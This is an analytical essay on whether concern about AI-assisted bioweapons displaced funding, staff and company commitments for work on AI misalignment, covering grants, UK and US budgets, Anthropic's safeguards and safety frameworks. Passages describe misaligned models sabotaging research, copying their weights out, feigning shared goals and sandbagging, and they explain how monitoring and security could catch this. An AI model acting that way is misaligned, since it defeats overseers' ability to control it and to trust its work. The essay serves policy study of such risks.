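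Mauroni also doubts that many people would try. A loner who wants to kill could buy a rifle, and a state that wants a biological weapon could use a familiar one such as anthrax. He challenges those who warn of the danger to name a terrorist group with such plans. He would rather improve security in laboratories and gather intelligence on possible attackers than regulate AI models.

If attackers prefer guns and bombs, Hersman and Nelson are right that other attacks are more probable. But people already know how to carry out such attacks, so AI may add little to the danger. The 1 in 10 chance in the invented example counts only attacks that AI makes possible, so it could be much too high.

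Mauroni's first obstacle, finding a strain, may also become easier to overcome, since an attacker might order synthetic DNA instead. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' screening and still assemble into a virus. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to stop using it.

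In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, the RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the related assumption that hands-on skill is a reliable barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows what a determined loner can learn, but it happened years before chatbots could have helped, so it doesn't show how much AI would add. It also involved an explosive, and by Hersman and Nelson's reasoning, success with one kind of weapon is weak evidence about another.

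Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This weakens the complaint that companies think only about lone attackers, but it doesn't explain why a state with its own experts would need a chatbot, which is the question Mauroni raises.

Mauroni is most clearly too pessimistic about cooperation. He thinks the partnerships Hersman and Nelson want will never happen, but Anthropic already works with the US Department of Energy to model the risk from nuclear weapons. A similar arrangement for chemical weapons is at least possible.

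Mauroni also discusses an argument by Junaid Nabi of RAND that deliberate biological attacks are the neglected risk. Nabi claims that spending on natural pandemics, including an almost $10 billion expansion of the national medical stockpile, crowds out measures such as tracking unusual equipment purchases. Nabi wants to consolidate the government's biodefence work, but Mauroni prefers specialised programmes for separate problems, which is close to what Hersman and Nelson want for AI tests.

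### Accidents

The Centre for the Governance of AI argues in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that people who assess AI's biological risks have concentrated on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to laboratory accidents, which can also cause disasters. AI lets more people attempt advanced biological work, and some of them will be hobbyists or staff of poorly equipped laboratories with little safety training. Accidents are frequent and usually do less harm than an attack would, but more work by less experienced people could cause more of them.

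OpenAI's framework includes accidents in its definition of CBRN risk, but its three levels measure only how far a model could help someone create a threat.

A test for misuse can make a model look safer because of faults that would cause accidents. Experts who tried Mythos 5.1 found that it made large errors of scale, presented guesses as real dose figures, and told users that practical obstacles were not a problem until someone challenged it. Users who knew the subject caught more of these errors than those who didn't. Anthropic concluded partly because of such weaknesses that the model could not replace a leading weapons expert, but the same weaknesses are a hazard for a well-meaning beginner in a laboratory.

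Measures against misuse and accidents often overlap. GovAI notes that tracking dangerous materials makes them harder to steal and keeps them away from untrained people. Safety training and reports of near misses can likewise expose work that someone is trying to hide. GovAI wants to keep measures against attackers and add biosafety measures, including a shared register of AI-related incidents and rules for when automated laboratories must stop an experiment.

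GovAI also wants users to show that they meet biosafety standards before they get access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. This proposal would build directly on work against misuse. Anthropic already vets users by hand before exempting them from its chemical and biological filters, and one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic checks these organisations' security and whether their work could increase the risk of harm, so it could ask for proof of biosafety training in the same review.

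## Money, staff and computing power

Open Philanthropy, which backed the Senate's AI advisers, is now called Coefficient Giving. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and also funds biosecurity, which is protection against dangerous outbreaks of any origin. One person has led both programmes since early 2025. If work on biological risks drew philanthropic money away from other AI risks, Coefficient Giving is a likely place for that to have happened.

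### Grants for AI safety and biosecurity

Coefficient Giving published its totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI figures cover technical safety research, security, and efforts to bring more people and organisations into the field.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
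| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the full year | Over $150 million by late summer | Periods differ |

Both programmes more than doubled in 2025, when biosecurity grants rose by $35 million. In the worst case for AI safety, it would otherwise have received that whole increase, for a total of $386 million instead of $351 million, a loss of about 9%.

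The real loss was probably smaller. In 2026 the foundation was also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare, so its programmes were not competing for a fixed total. It spent more on AI because its staff had come to think that AI powerful enough to transform society might arrive within a few years, and because they wanted organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. But the published totals start in 2024, so they can't show whether biosecurity took money from AI safety in 2023, when bioweapons first became the leading example.

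Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, so biosecurity could displace AI safety by taking up the hours of the people who approve grants, even while both budgets grow. The foundation has tried to spend less time on each grant. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which was about as much as all the biosecurity grants it had reported for 2026 combined.

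Coefficient Giving has published no separate total for AI-related biological risk, and one would be hard to calculate. Its *Request for proposals biosecurity* names two examples of new biological threats, viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which other organisms might be unable to break down. Scientists might be able to create them without AI, or AI could help them do it sooner. A grant for better protective masks would help against either threat, and against natural influenza too. Depending on how one classifies such grants, AI-related risk could account for a small part of the $150 million or nearly all of it.

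Other foundations provide a larger share of AI safety funding than they used to. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of rough estimates for people seeking grants, attributes nearly three quarters of the listed donations for AI safety in 2025 to Coefficient Giving, but only about 56% of those expected in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

One of the newcomers, the OpenAI Foundation, does have a shared pool. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* expects it to give about $250 million in 2026. If the programme's total is fixed, spending more on biosecurity leaves less for the other three subjects. But if fear of bioweapons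 helped persuade the foundation to start the programme, model safety may still have gained. The estimate does not divide the $250 million by subject, so it cannot be used to calculate the displacement rate.

### Biodefence budgets in the United States and Britain

American biodefence suffered cuts despite three years of warnings. Former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (August 2026) said that as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. The team shrank rapidly after Donald Trump returned to office, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The White House relied on a changing handful of people, including a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. It also removed everyone from its pandemic preparedness office,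 then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026.

The Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy think tank, analysed the budgets and found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration then proposed further cuts, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The council concluded that the administration's funding requests did not match its rhetoric. A White House official replied that the commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", but did not answer questions about staffing.

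One of the proposed cuts is to ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. Its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would give it $3.3 billion, $355 million (about 10%) less than the year before. ASPR also prepares for other disasters, and its total budget can fall while particular biodefence programmes grow. Congress would have to agree to the cut.

This makes it hard to argue that fear of AI-assisted bioterrorism moved federal money from misalignment into biodefence. The displacement rate is meaningful only if the warnings increased funding for biology. Perhaps the cuts would have been deeper without the warnings, but no published figures show this. There is also no sign that the savings went to other AI risks. The council blamed general programme cuts and reorganisations, and a government that cuts a vaccine programme would not normally spend the money on testing AI models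 for deception.

By the summer of 2026 the administration was taking more interest in biological risks, and OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on them. But that spring, the administration had dropped its resistance to government oversight of new models because some could hack into computer networks. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was still calling for the White House to restore its capacity.

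In Britain, concern about AI brought money to biology. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports a package of about £600 million in October, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI. The largest part went to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. Those two items make up more than a quarter of the package. Much of this work should also help against natural outbreaks.

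OpenAI and Anthropic offered the initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits and the government's share make up the "up to £300mn" in backing that the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports for the laboratory. Even if the companies would have given alignment researchers the same amount, the credits would have been worth less to those researchers than the headline figure suggests. A company can price credits well above what it costs to run the models, and researchers can't use them to pay salaries.

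### Public money for alignment

The closest British counterpart on misalignment is the Alignment Project, an international grant programme led by the AI Security Institute (AISI). It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it had chosen its first 60 projects, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Researchers at 466 institutions submitted more than 800 applications, from which AISI invited 101 full proposals.

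The average grant was therefore about £450,000. At that average, funding the 41 full proposals that AISI turned down would have cost about £18 million, roughly a ninth of the £165 million for the biosecurity laboratory and countermeasures. But expert reviewers also judged the proposals on quality, so AISI might have rejected some of the 41 even with more money.

Later events look more like crowding out. In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to open another grant round that summer. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. In October the government announced the biosecurity laboratory.

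The order of events is the only evidence that one caused the other. The Alignment Project's 16 backers included companies, foundations, and Canadian and Australian public bodies, and British ministers could not simply have moved those backers' money to a laboratory. Other funding for alignment was growing quickly. Resolution, led by AISI's former chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the value of the Alignment Project.

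AISI's own budget is also inconclusive. The British science ministry, DSIT, gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million a year after that, through 2029/30. The £165 million for biosecurity is nearly three times the planned annual budget. A fall of £6 million a year would matter to a testing institute, but DSIT made this plan before the government announced the laboratory, and the plan doesn't link the reduction to biology.

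The ministry lists AISI's funding as a single sum, and the institute has not published a breakdown by risk. There is no public breakdown for the American institute either. These institutes may spend too much on biology, but nobody can show that from their accounts.

The AI Security Institute also does not report how much computing power each team uses, though it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British public computing facilities. Biology probably uses less than you would expect from the number of tests, because multiple-choice questions take little computing and laboratory trials mostly take people's time. An AI agent that works on a task for hours needs far more computing.

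### What the 5% figure covers

Since mid-2025, Anthropic has used classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a bioweapon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts their cost at "close to 5% of total inference costs" for some models in *The Adolescence of Technology*. This is the best-known figure for what biological safeguards cost an AI company.

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests, so the figure is a share of the cost of serving customers. It leaves out the cost of training models, researchers' salaries and the biology tests themselves, and it is not an average for the whole company. Converting it to a share of Anthropic's safety research would require the company's total inference costs and its safety budget, and Amodei gives neither.

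Suppose, as an invented example, that a company spends $1 billion a year running a model, including $50 million on classifiers. If an hour on one chip costs $2, that $50 million buys 25 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 2,850 chips busy all year. If an alignment experiment takes 10,000 chip-hours, the company could instead use that computing power to run 2,500 experiments.

Researchers have to design those experiments and interpret the results. If the company has 20 alignment researchers and each can handle 25 experiments a year, they can run only 500, which would cost $10 million. They couldn't use the other $40 million until the company hired more people.

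The researchers might not even get the $10 million. Amodei describes the classifiers as a cost that cuts into profit margins, so a company that turned them off could keep the savings, lower its prices or answer about 5% more requests. If the company would have given $5 million of the $50 million to alignment, the displacement rate is 0.1. If competition would have forced it to pass all the savings on to customers, the rate is 0.

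Amodei also worries about this competition because a company that removes its classifiers saves money while the whole world bears the added risk of an attack, and companies don't have to keep them. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but everyone ends up worse off if all do. If he is right, money taken from biological safeguards is more likely to go toward cheaper products than toward work on misalignment.

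The classifiers also cost about twice as much to run when customers send twice as many requests, though the company earns more too. A research budget doesn't grow automatically with use. Comparing the two in a single year can make biology look like a growing priority when the company has only gained customers.

The 5% also doesn't measure how worried Amodei is about each risk. He worries most about biological attacks among the things individuals and small groups might do with AI. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. But he thinks people should probably worry substantially more about governments and other powerful actors using AI to seize power. A filter on customers' requests would do little to stop a government that controls its own models, so Anthropic could take that danger very seriously and still spend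 almost nothing on classifiers for it.

### Who could have worked on misalignment

There is no reliable count of how many people work on each AI risk across companies, governments and nonprofits. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts staff who make grants for AI safety, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, but not the researchers they fund. AISI's technical team had a little over 30 people in May 2024 and later grew to more than 100, but AISI doesn't report how many of them work on biology.

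The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas, and three of them (alignment, control and autonomy) concern systems that might act against people's wishes. Biology is not among the seven, although the institute has a team for it, so the list can't replace a count of staff in each area. The staff totals do show that the institute could hire biologists without shrinking its other teams, but it might have hired more alignment researchers if it had needed fewer biologists.

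Whether the biologists could have done alignment work instead depends on what they know. The Alignment Project deliberately funded people outside computer science, in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are adapting their field's theories of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, which they can do fairly directly. Virologists' laboratory skills transfer less easily, so most of the biologists who now test AI models would probably otherwise have stayed in biology.

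The same goes for the White House's biosecurity staff, whose job was to coordinate the agencies that deal with biological hazards and to advise senior officials. Their departure would have helped work on misalignment only if the White House had reassigned their posts to it or they had taken it up themselves. The former officials did not describe either happening.

The engineers on biology teams are harder to replace. AISI published two studies by its chemistry and biology team on October 26, 2026. One tested whether developers can make downloadable protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The method worked, but further training could undo it. The other tested whether AI agents that write code could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, which would let people bypass access controls on those tools.

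Such studies need people who can train models and run agents, and alignment teams want the same people. Losing them could hurt an alignment team more than losing money would, because AI safety and biosecurity have too few people to work on all the promising projects, according to Coefficient Giving.

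## Whether company commitments built around biology serve against misalignment

Assigning scarce engineers to biological safeguards takes less away from work on misalignment if the safeguards also help against misaligned models. Anthropic built its strongest biological safeguards to keep an if-then commitment, a promise to add them once a model became dangerous enough. Work on misalignment could benefit from the safeguards themselves or from the practice of making such promises.

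### Karnofsky's worked example

In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky worked through one commitment in detail. It starts with a "tripwire", an ability that makes extra safeguards necessary. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious user through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, with perhaps more than a 10% chance of success. He imagines a user with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise.

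The developer tests its models to see how close they are to the tripwire. Because tests are imprecise, Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin and adding safeguards when a model seems to be getting close.

The developer then has to meet two conditions. First, even determined users must be reliably unable to get the dangerous advice from the model. The developer can check this by having testers, perhaps from outside the company, try to extract it. Second, terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

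Karnofsky thought people who disagree about the danger could still agree on such a promise. Those who expect dangerous models soon would expect safeguards soon, while sceptics would expect the company to do little more than run tests. The promise would also give the company a deadline for hiring and research. He hoped the format would work for other risks because many of them call for the same safeguards. Strong security for model weights, for example, might help against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

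Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, extended the format to six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for mass persuasion, and one for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research. He also added a safeguard, "assurance against rogue AI", meaning a strong plan to prevent, detect or counter a model that seeks power against people's wishes. But he wrote that the science was young and that nobody knew when developers would be able to do this reliably. Misalignment therefore had a place in the format by the end of 2024, but developers did not yet know what safeguards to promise.

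Karnofsky had also warned in the primer that the format does not suit every risk. It works best where people can prevent a catastrophe by preparing for it. Harm that builds up through many smaller incidents may be too hard to foresee, and he thought governments and companies might do better to watch for it and react. Much structural risk, such as a gradual loss of workers' bargaining power, builds up this way. Misalignment could cause either kind of harm, since a model might commit one disastrous act of sabotage or make many small decisions that slowly weaken human control.

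### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's version of the format used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The company modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its first policy, from September 2023, named bioweapons as the "first area of effort" in testing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

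Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after inconclusive tests of whether the model could help with CBRN weapons. The previous October, Anthropic had published plans for four layers of safeguards against misuse. Staff would vet users who needed exemptions, and classifiers would check requests and answers in real time. In a slower check, a cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. If someone found a jailbreak, a response team would retrain the classifiers to block it.

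Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many departments had to cooperate to make the company's models harder to jailbreak. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs low. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure companies offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without something very much like this policy.

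He is much less sure that this was worth the effort, and says that weapons made by novices are not among the very worst dangers from AI. He led the policy's rewrite in 2026, so he has an interest in showing both that such policies work and that the old one needed changing.

Other developers soon took similar steps. Zach Stein-Perlman, who rates AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, listed them in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). In July 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Agent needed biological safeguards, and in August it said the same of GPT-5. Also in August, Google DeepMind reported possible CBRN abilities in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI said that Grok 4 needed safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards worked. Google DeepMind had published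 almost none, and xAI did not explain what its "filters" were.

Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for this, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later built similar classifiers for bioweapons. But the four companies' models became good at biology at about the same time, so the others might have added safeguards that summer without Anthropic's example.

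### Which safeguards carry over to misalignment

Security for model weights also protects in part against misalignment. A model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer would have to get past some of the same barriers as a thief. One of Anthropic's main ASL-3 measures limits how much data can leave its network at a time, which makes a file as large as a model's weights hard to remove unnoticed. Stein-Perlman says a developer has little room to put safety first if competitors can steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research. He also thinks some security measures would help against an AI system that misbehaves while the company uses it internally.

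But a misaligned model could do serious damage without leaving the company. Anthropic made this point when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. In the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that for CBRN weapons it mostly feared large numbers of people using a jailbreak, so the few employees able to steal the model added little risk. For models that could automate AI research, it mostly feared sabotage by the AI systems, which generally does not depend on stolen weights.

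Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the original standard. He also thought the exclusion covered too many people, since an outside attacker can often hack an insider's account. The exclusion also matters for misalignment, because an AI agent with access to a company's code and computers has more in common with an insider than with an outside thief. Protection against insiders might therefore have been the most useful part of the standard.

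Some crowding out may have happened within security as well. Karnofsky worries that the focus on model weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

Filters on users' requests help least against misalignment, because a classifier for dangerous biology won't catch a model that sabotages code. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recommends that researchers guard against misalignment by examining a model's internal workings for signs of hidden aims, trying to provoke bad behaviour before release, and watching the model closely afterwards.

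The monitoring systems built for the filters could still help against misalignment. A company that already checks every conversation for weapons advice could add a check for sabotage. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on its own AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. This resembles the slower monitoring in its 2024 plans for biology. But security teams have long searched logs for intruders, so Anthropic could have had the idea without any biological safeguards.

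Incident procedures built around biology are partly useful against misalignment. Once staff know that a model is dangerous, they can restrict access to it, stop its training or withdraw it, whatever the danger is. But misalignment is much harder to detect than misuse. Someone who discovers a jailbreak can show the company that it works, whereas sabotage by a model may look like an ordinary error. Misalignment also has no known fix equivalent to retraining a classifier to block the latest jailbreak.

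Outside review is also useful against misalignment if the reviewers understand misalignment. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share the goals its developers are training it to have. Reviewers can publish their disagreements with the company, subject to confidentiality rules. But Anthropic requires a full review only when a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and leaves important information out of the public version. A separate yearly audit checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether they made its models safe.

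The clearest spillover from biology to misalignment is in how Anthropic reports risk. It wrote a report in May 2025 to justify its ASL-3 safeguards, and found the exercise so useful that it now publishes broader "risk reports" every three to six months. These must cover misalignment and automated AI research as well as chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says the original report also made staff more careful, because anyone who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

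Anthropic took a similar precautionary approach to misalignment. Its policy at the time required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals in any model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold but found this increasingly hard to establish. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, much as it had activated ASL-3 without proof that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous.

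### The dispute among safety researchers

Stein-Perlman thinks preventing misuse through a company's own service is much easier than preventing misalignment, and less important. He argues that developers largely know how to block harmful answers and, in the worst case, can stop offering a model widely. He also argues that people would notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic, and that a company's filters only need to keep its own model from adding to the danger from models that attackers can already download or steal.

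He drew a pessimistic conclusion from the safeguards of 2025. If companies were handling the easier problem unevenly, he saw little reason to trust them to handle misalignment or protect models from hostile states. An optimist could answer that companies learn by working on easier problems first. Both could be right, because a company might get better at running safeguards and still not know which ones would work against a misaligned model.

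The same disagreement came up when Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's Safeguards team, advertised jobs in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. One commenter replied that most people qualified for these jobs could do something better, such as work on misalignment. Anthropic's filters do nothing about other companies' products or about downloadable models, which the commenter thought were six to twelve months behind the best ones. Anthropic's research on misalignment, by contrast, might improve safety at several companies.

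Orr replied that he "100%" endorsed work on alignment, but said good safeguards at one company put pressure on others to improve. He had worked at Google DeepMind and said Anthropic's actions had influenced him there. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic could spread its methods by publishing the research behind its safeguards.

In a further reply, a commenter wrote that "the main case for working on safeguards is transfer to misalignment risk", through both technical methods and the politics of getting safeguards adopted. The commenter thought safeguards work could reasonably help with misalignment about as much as joining Anthropic's alignment science team, especially if the person deliberately looked for methods that would transfer. The commenter still advised people who care most about misalignment to work on it directly unless they had a particular advantage elsewhere.

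The loss to misalignment work depends on who takes the safeguards jobs and how much of their work also helps against misalignment. Suppose a safeguards team hires 20 people, five of whom would otherwise have worked on misalignment.

| Share of safeguards work that also helps against misalignment | Loss | Gain | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 person-years | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5 person-years | 2 person-years | 0.15 |
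| 25% | 5 person-years | 5 person-years | 0 |
| 40% | 5 person-years | 8 person-years | −0.15 |

Nobody in the exchange offered figures for either quantity. Orr advertised for people with a strong background in machine learning but did not require experience in safety, which suggests he expected to recruit some people from outside the field. If most of his recruits came from ordinary software companies, even modest transfer to misalignment could make up for losing the few who would otherwise have worked on it.

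Karnofsky warns that burdensome commitments with modest benefits can also divert a company's safety staff from what should be their top priorities. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for a full round of tests every three months. The company extended the interval to six months in 2024 because the schedule had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The schedule applied to dangerous-capability tests in general, so biology was only partly responsible for the shortage of time.

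### What the policies promise about misalignment

If a focus on biology had narrowed companies' view of risk, their policies would probably contain weaker promises about misalignment than about misuse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked this for twelve companies as part of a wider rating in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each policy on 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard.

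Safeguards against loss of control had a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. Scores for safeguards against misuse ranged from 10% to 40%. Cohere left out AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, arguing that research on the danger was too immature. xAI set a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for harm from misuse, but set none for loss of control.

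These scores measure only written promises. Stelling and colleagues did not count system cards, so Anthropic's long alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 did not affect its score. They also rated Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

Besides biology, Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that abilities at that original level did not require ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the threshold into a trigger for further testing and added a new threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. The current version of the rewritten policy, in force since July 2026, has a separate threshold for misalignment.

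| | Known chemical or biological weapons | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon | People rely heavily on the system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep filters, access controls, searches for jailbreaks and security at least as strong as under ASL-3 | Report the systems' abilities and tendencies, how the company monitors them, and the overall risk |
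| Recommendation for all developers | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |

The misalignment threshold keeps the if-then format of the biological one, but it depends on where people use a system and how much they trust it, as well as on what the system can do. To meet the recommendation, a developer may also need evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive people or sabotage their work.

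Anthropic's own plan, however, is weaker for misalignment. Anthropic promises specific protections against known weapons, but for misalignment it mainly promises to report what it finds. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic also commits to more safeguards, including systematic alignment assessments and searchable logs of its development work.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed closer to the biological format in the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Google DeepMind's misalignment thresholds concerned a model's ability to reason about how to achieve its goals, including in ways that people could not monitor. The company called these thresholds "exploratory" and did not say how much risk it would accept. OpenAI's policy covered sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. It also listed five conditions that could show a misaligned model was safe enough,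 including that the model could not carry out the relevant tasks by itself.

Testing for ability is a sensible first step, because a model that cannot commit sabotage is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. Once a model is capable of sabotage, the developer has to show instead that people could catch it or that the model would not attempt it. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's plan was good in the abstract but not credible without more detail. He expected OpenAI to rely on the weaker of the conditions it had listed.

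### Did biology cause the gaps?

Immature research explains the limited promises on misalignment at least as well as the focus on biology does. A company can promise a filter because its engineers know how to build one, but nobody can yet promise a reliable way to detect a model's hidden aims. The policies were also weak in general, with a median overall score of 18%.

Work on biology did not generally lead companies to neglect misalignment. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had at least rough plans to develop safeguards against loss of control, and all three had added safeguards against biological misuse by August 2025. These companies may simply do more about safety of every kind. But if biological safeguards had used up the effort available for misalignment, these companies would probably have less to say about misalignment than companies that did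 little on biology.

There is better evidence of a different kind of narrowing, toward risks that companies have already identified. Almost all twelve companies scored zero on having a process to discover new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Stelling and colleagues found that the policies focused on predefined categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. An if-then commitment encourages this, since a company has to name a danger before it can promise a safeguard against it. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the most important risks might not be the ones then getting attention.

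Biology and misalignment differ most on the promise to pause. Anthropic built its biological safeguards while continuing to develop and release models. No one knows whether developers can do the same for misalignment, so a pause might be the only thing a company could promise with confidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause development unilaterally. It now commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong safeguards, though it may still choose to pause in others. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as abandoning a commitment not to go ahead if it would be dangerous.

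Karnofsky defends the change partly by citing Anthropic's experience with biology. Nine months after it activated ASL-3, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a large randomised trial. He thinks that if one company paused on such uncertain evidence, others would probably see it as a false alarm and carry on. The threat of a pause had also pressured staff to conclude that models were still below the higher thresholds, though he does not think they made unreasonable decisions.

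He concludes that public promises work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, as robust filters turned out to be. He is not confident that a company could make the risk from a misaligned, possibly superintelligent system very low, however hard it tried. He thinks developers might learn how to prevent the danger, perhaps with AI's help, but sees a real chance that they will only be able to make an educated guess about its size.

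## Whether the biological case built the safety institutes and reporting rules

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else had the power to enforce it. But governments can create testing bodies and pass laws that a company cannot rewrite. Some people think fear of bioweapons helped bring about some of these bodies and laws.

The claim is that fear of a biological attack wins political support, which politicians use to set up an institute or pass a rule that later expands to cover wider risks such as loss of control. If the institute or rule covered those risks from the start, fear of a biological attack may still have helped win support for it, but the remit did not expand later as the claim says.

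### How Britain's institute began

The British government announced the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2023, three months before Dario Amodei warned the Senate about biological attacks. Its first purpose was partly economic. Ministers had set aside £100 million to help Britain adopt safe AI, according to a September 2023 statement to the UK Parliament. The pandemic mainly influenced how the taskforce was run, because ministers modelled it on the fast-moving Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

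Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, had published an essay in the Financial Times that April about slowing the race to "God-like AI". In June, also before Amodei's testimony, several large AI companies promised the taskforce early access to their models. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in May, so ministers may have heard about bioweapons in private.

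Biology was prominent by September, when the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples of danger: AI that writes software well could increase cyber threats, and AI that models biology well could increase biological ones. The taskforce's first seven advisers included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but nobody known mainly for work on biological weapons.

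The taskforce's partners covered an equally broad range of risks. By the end of October it had 11, according to its second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Gryphon Scientific brought expertise in biology. ARC Evals, now called METR, tested whether models could copy themselves and keep running, and Apollo Research studied deceptive alignment. Heidy Khlaaf, whose later paper *Mind the Gap* criticised the fixation on CBRN weapons, led the work on cyber risk at another partner, Trail of Bits.

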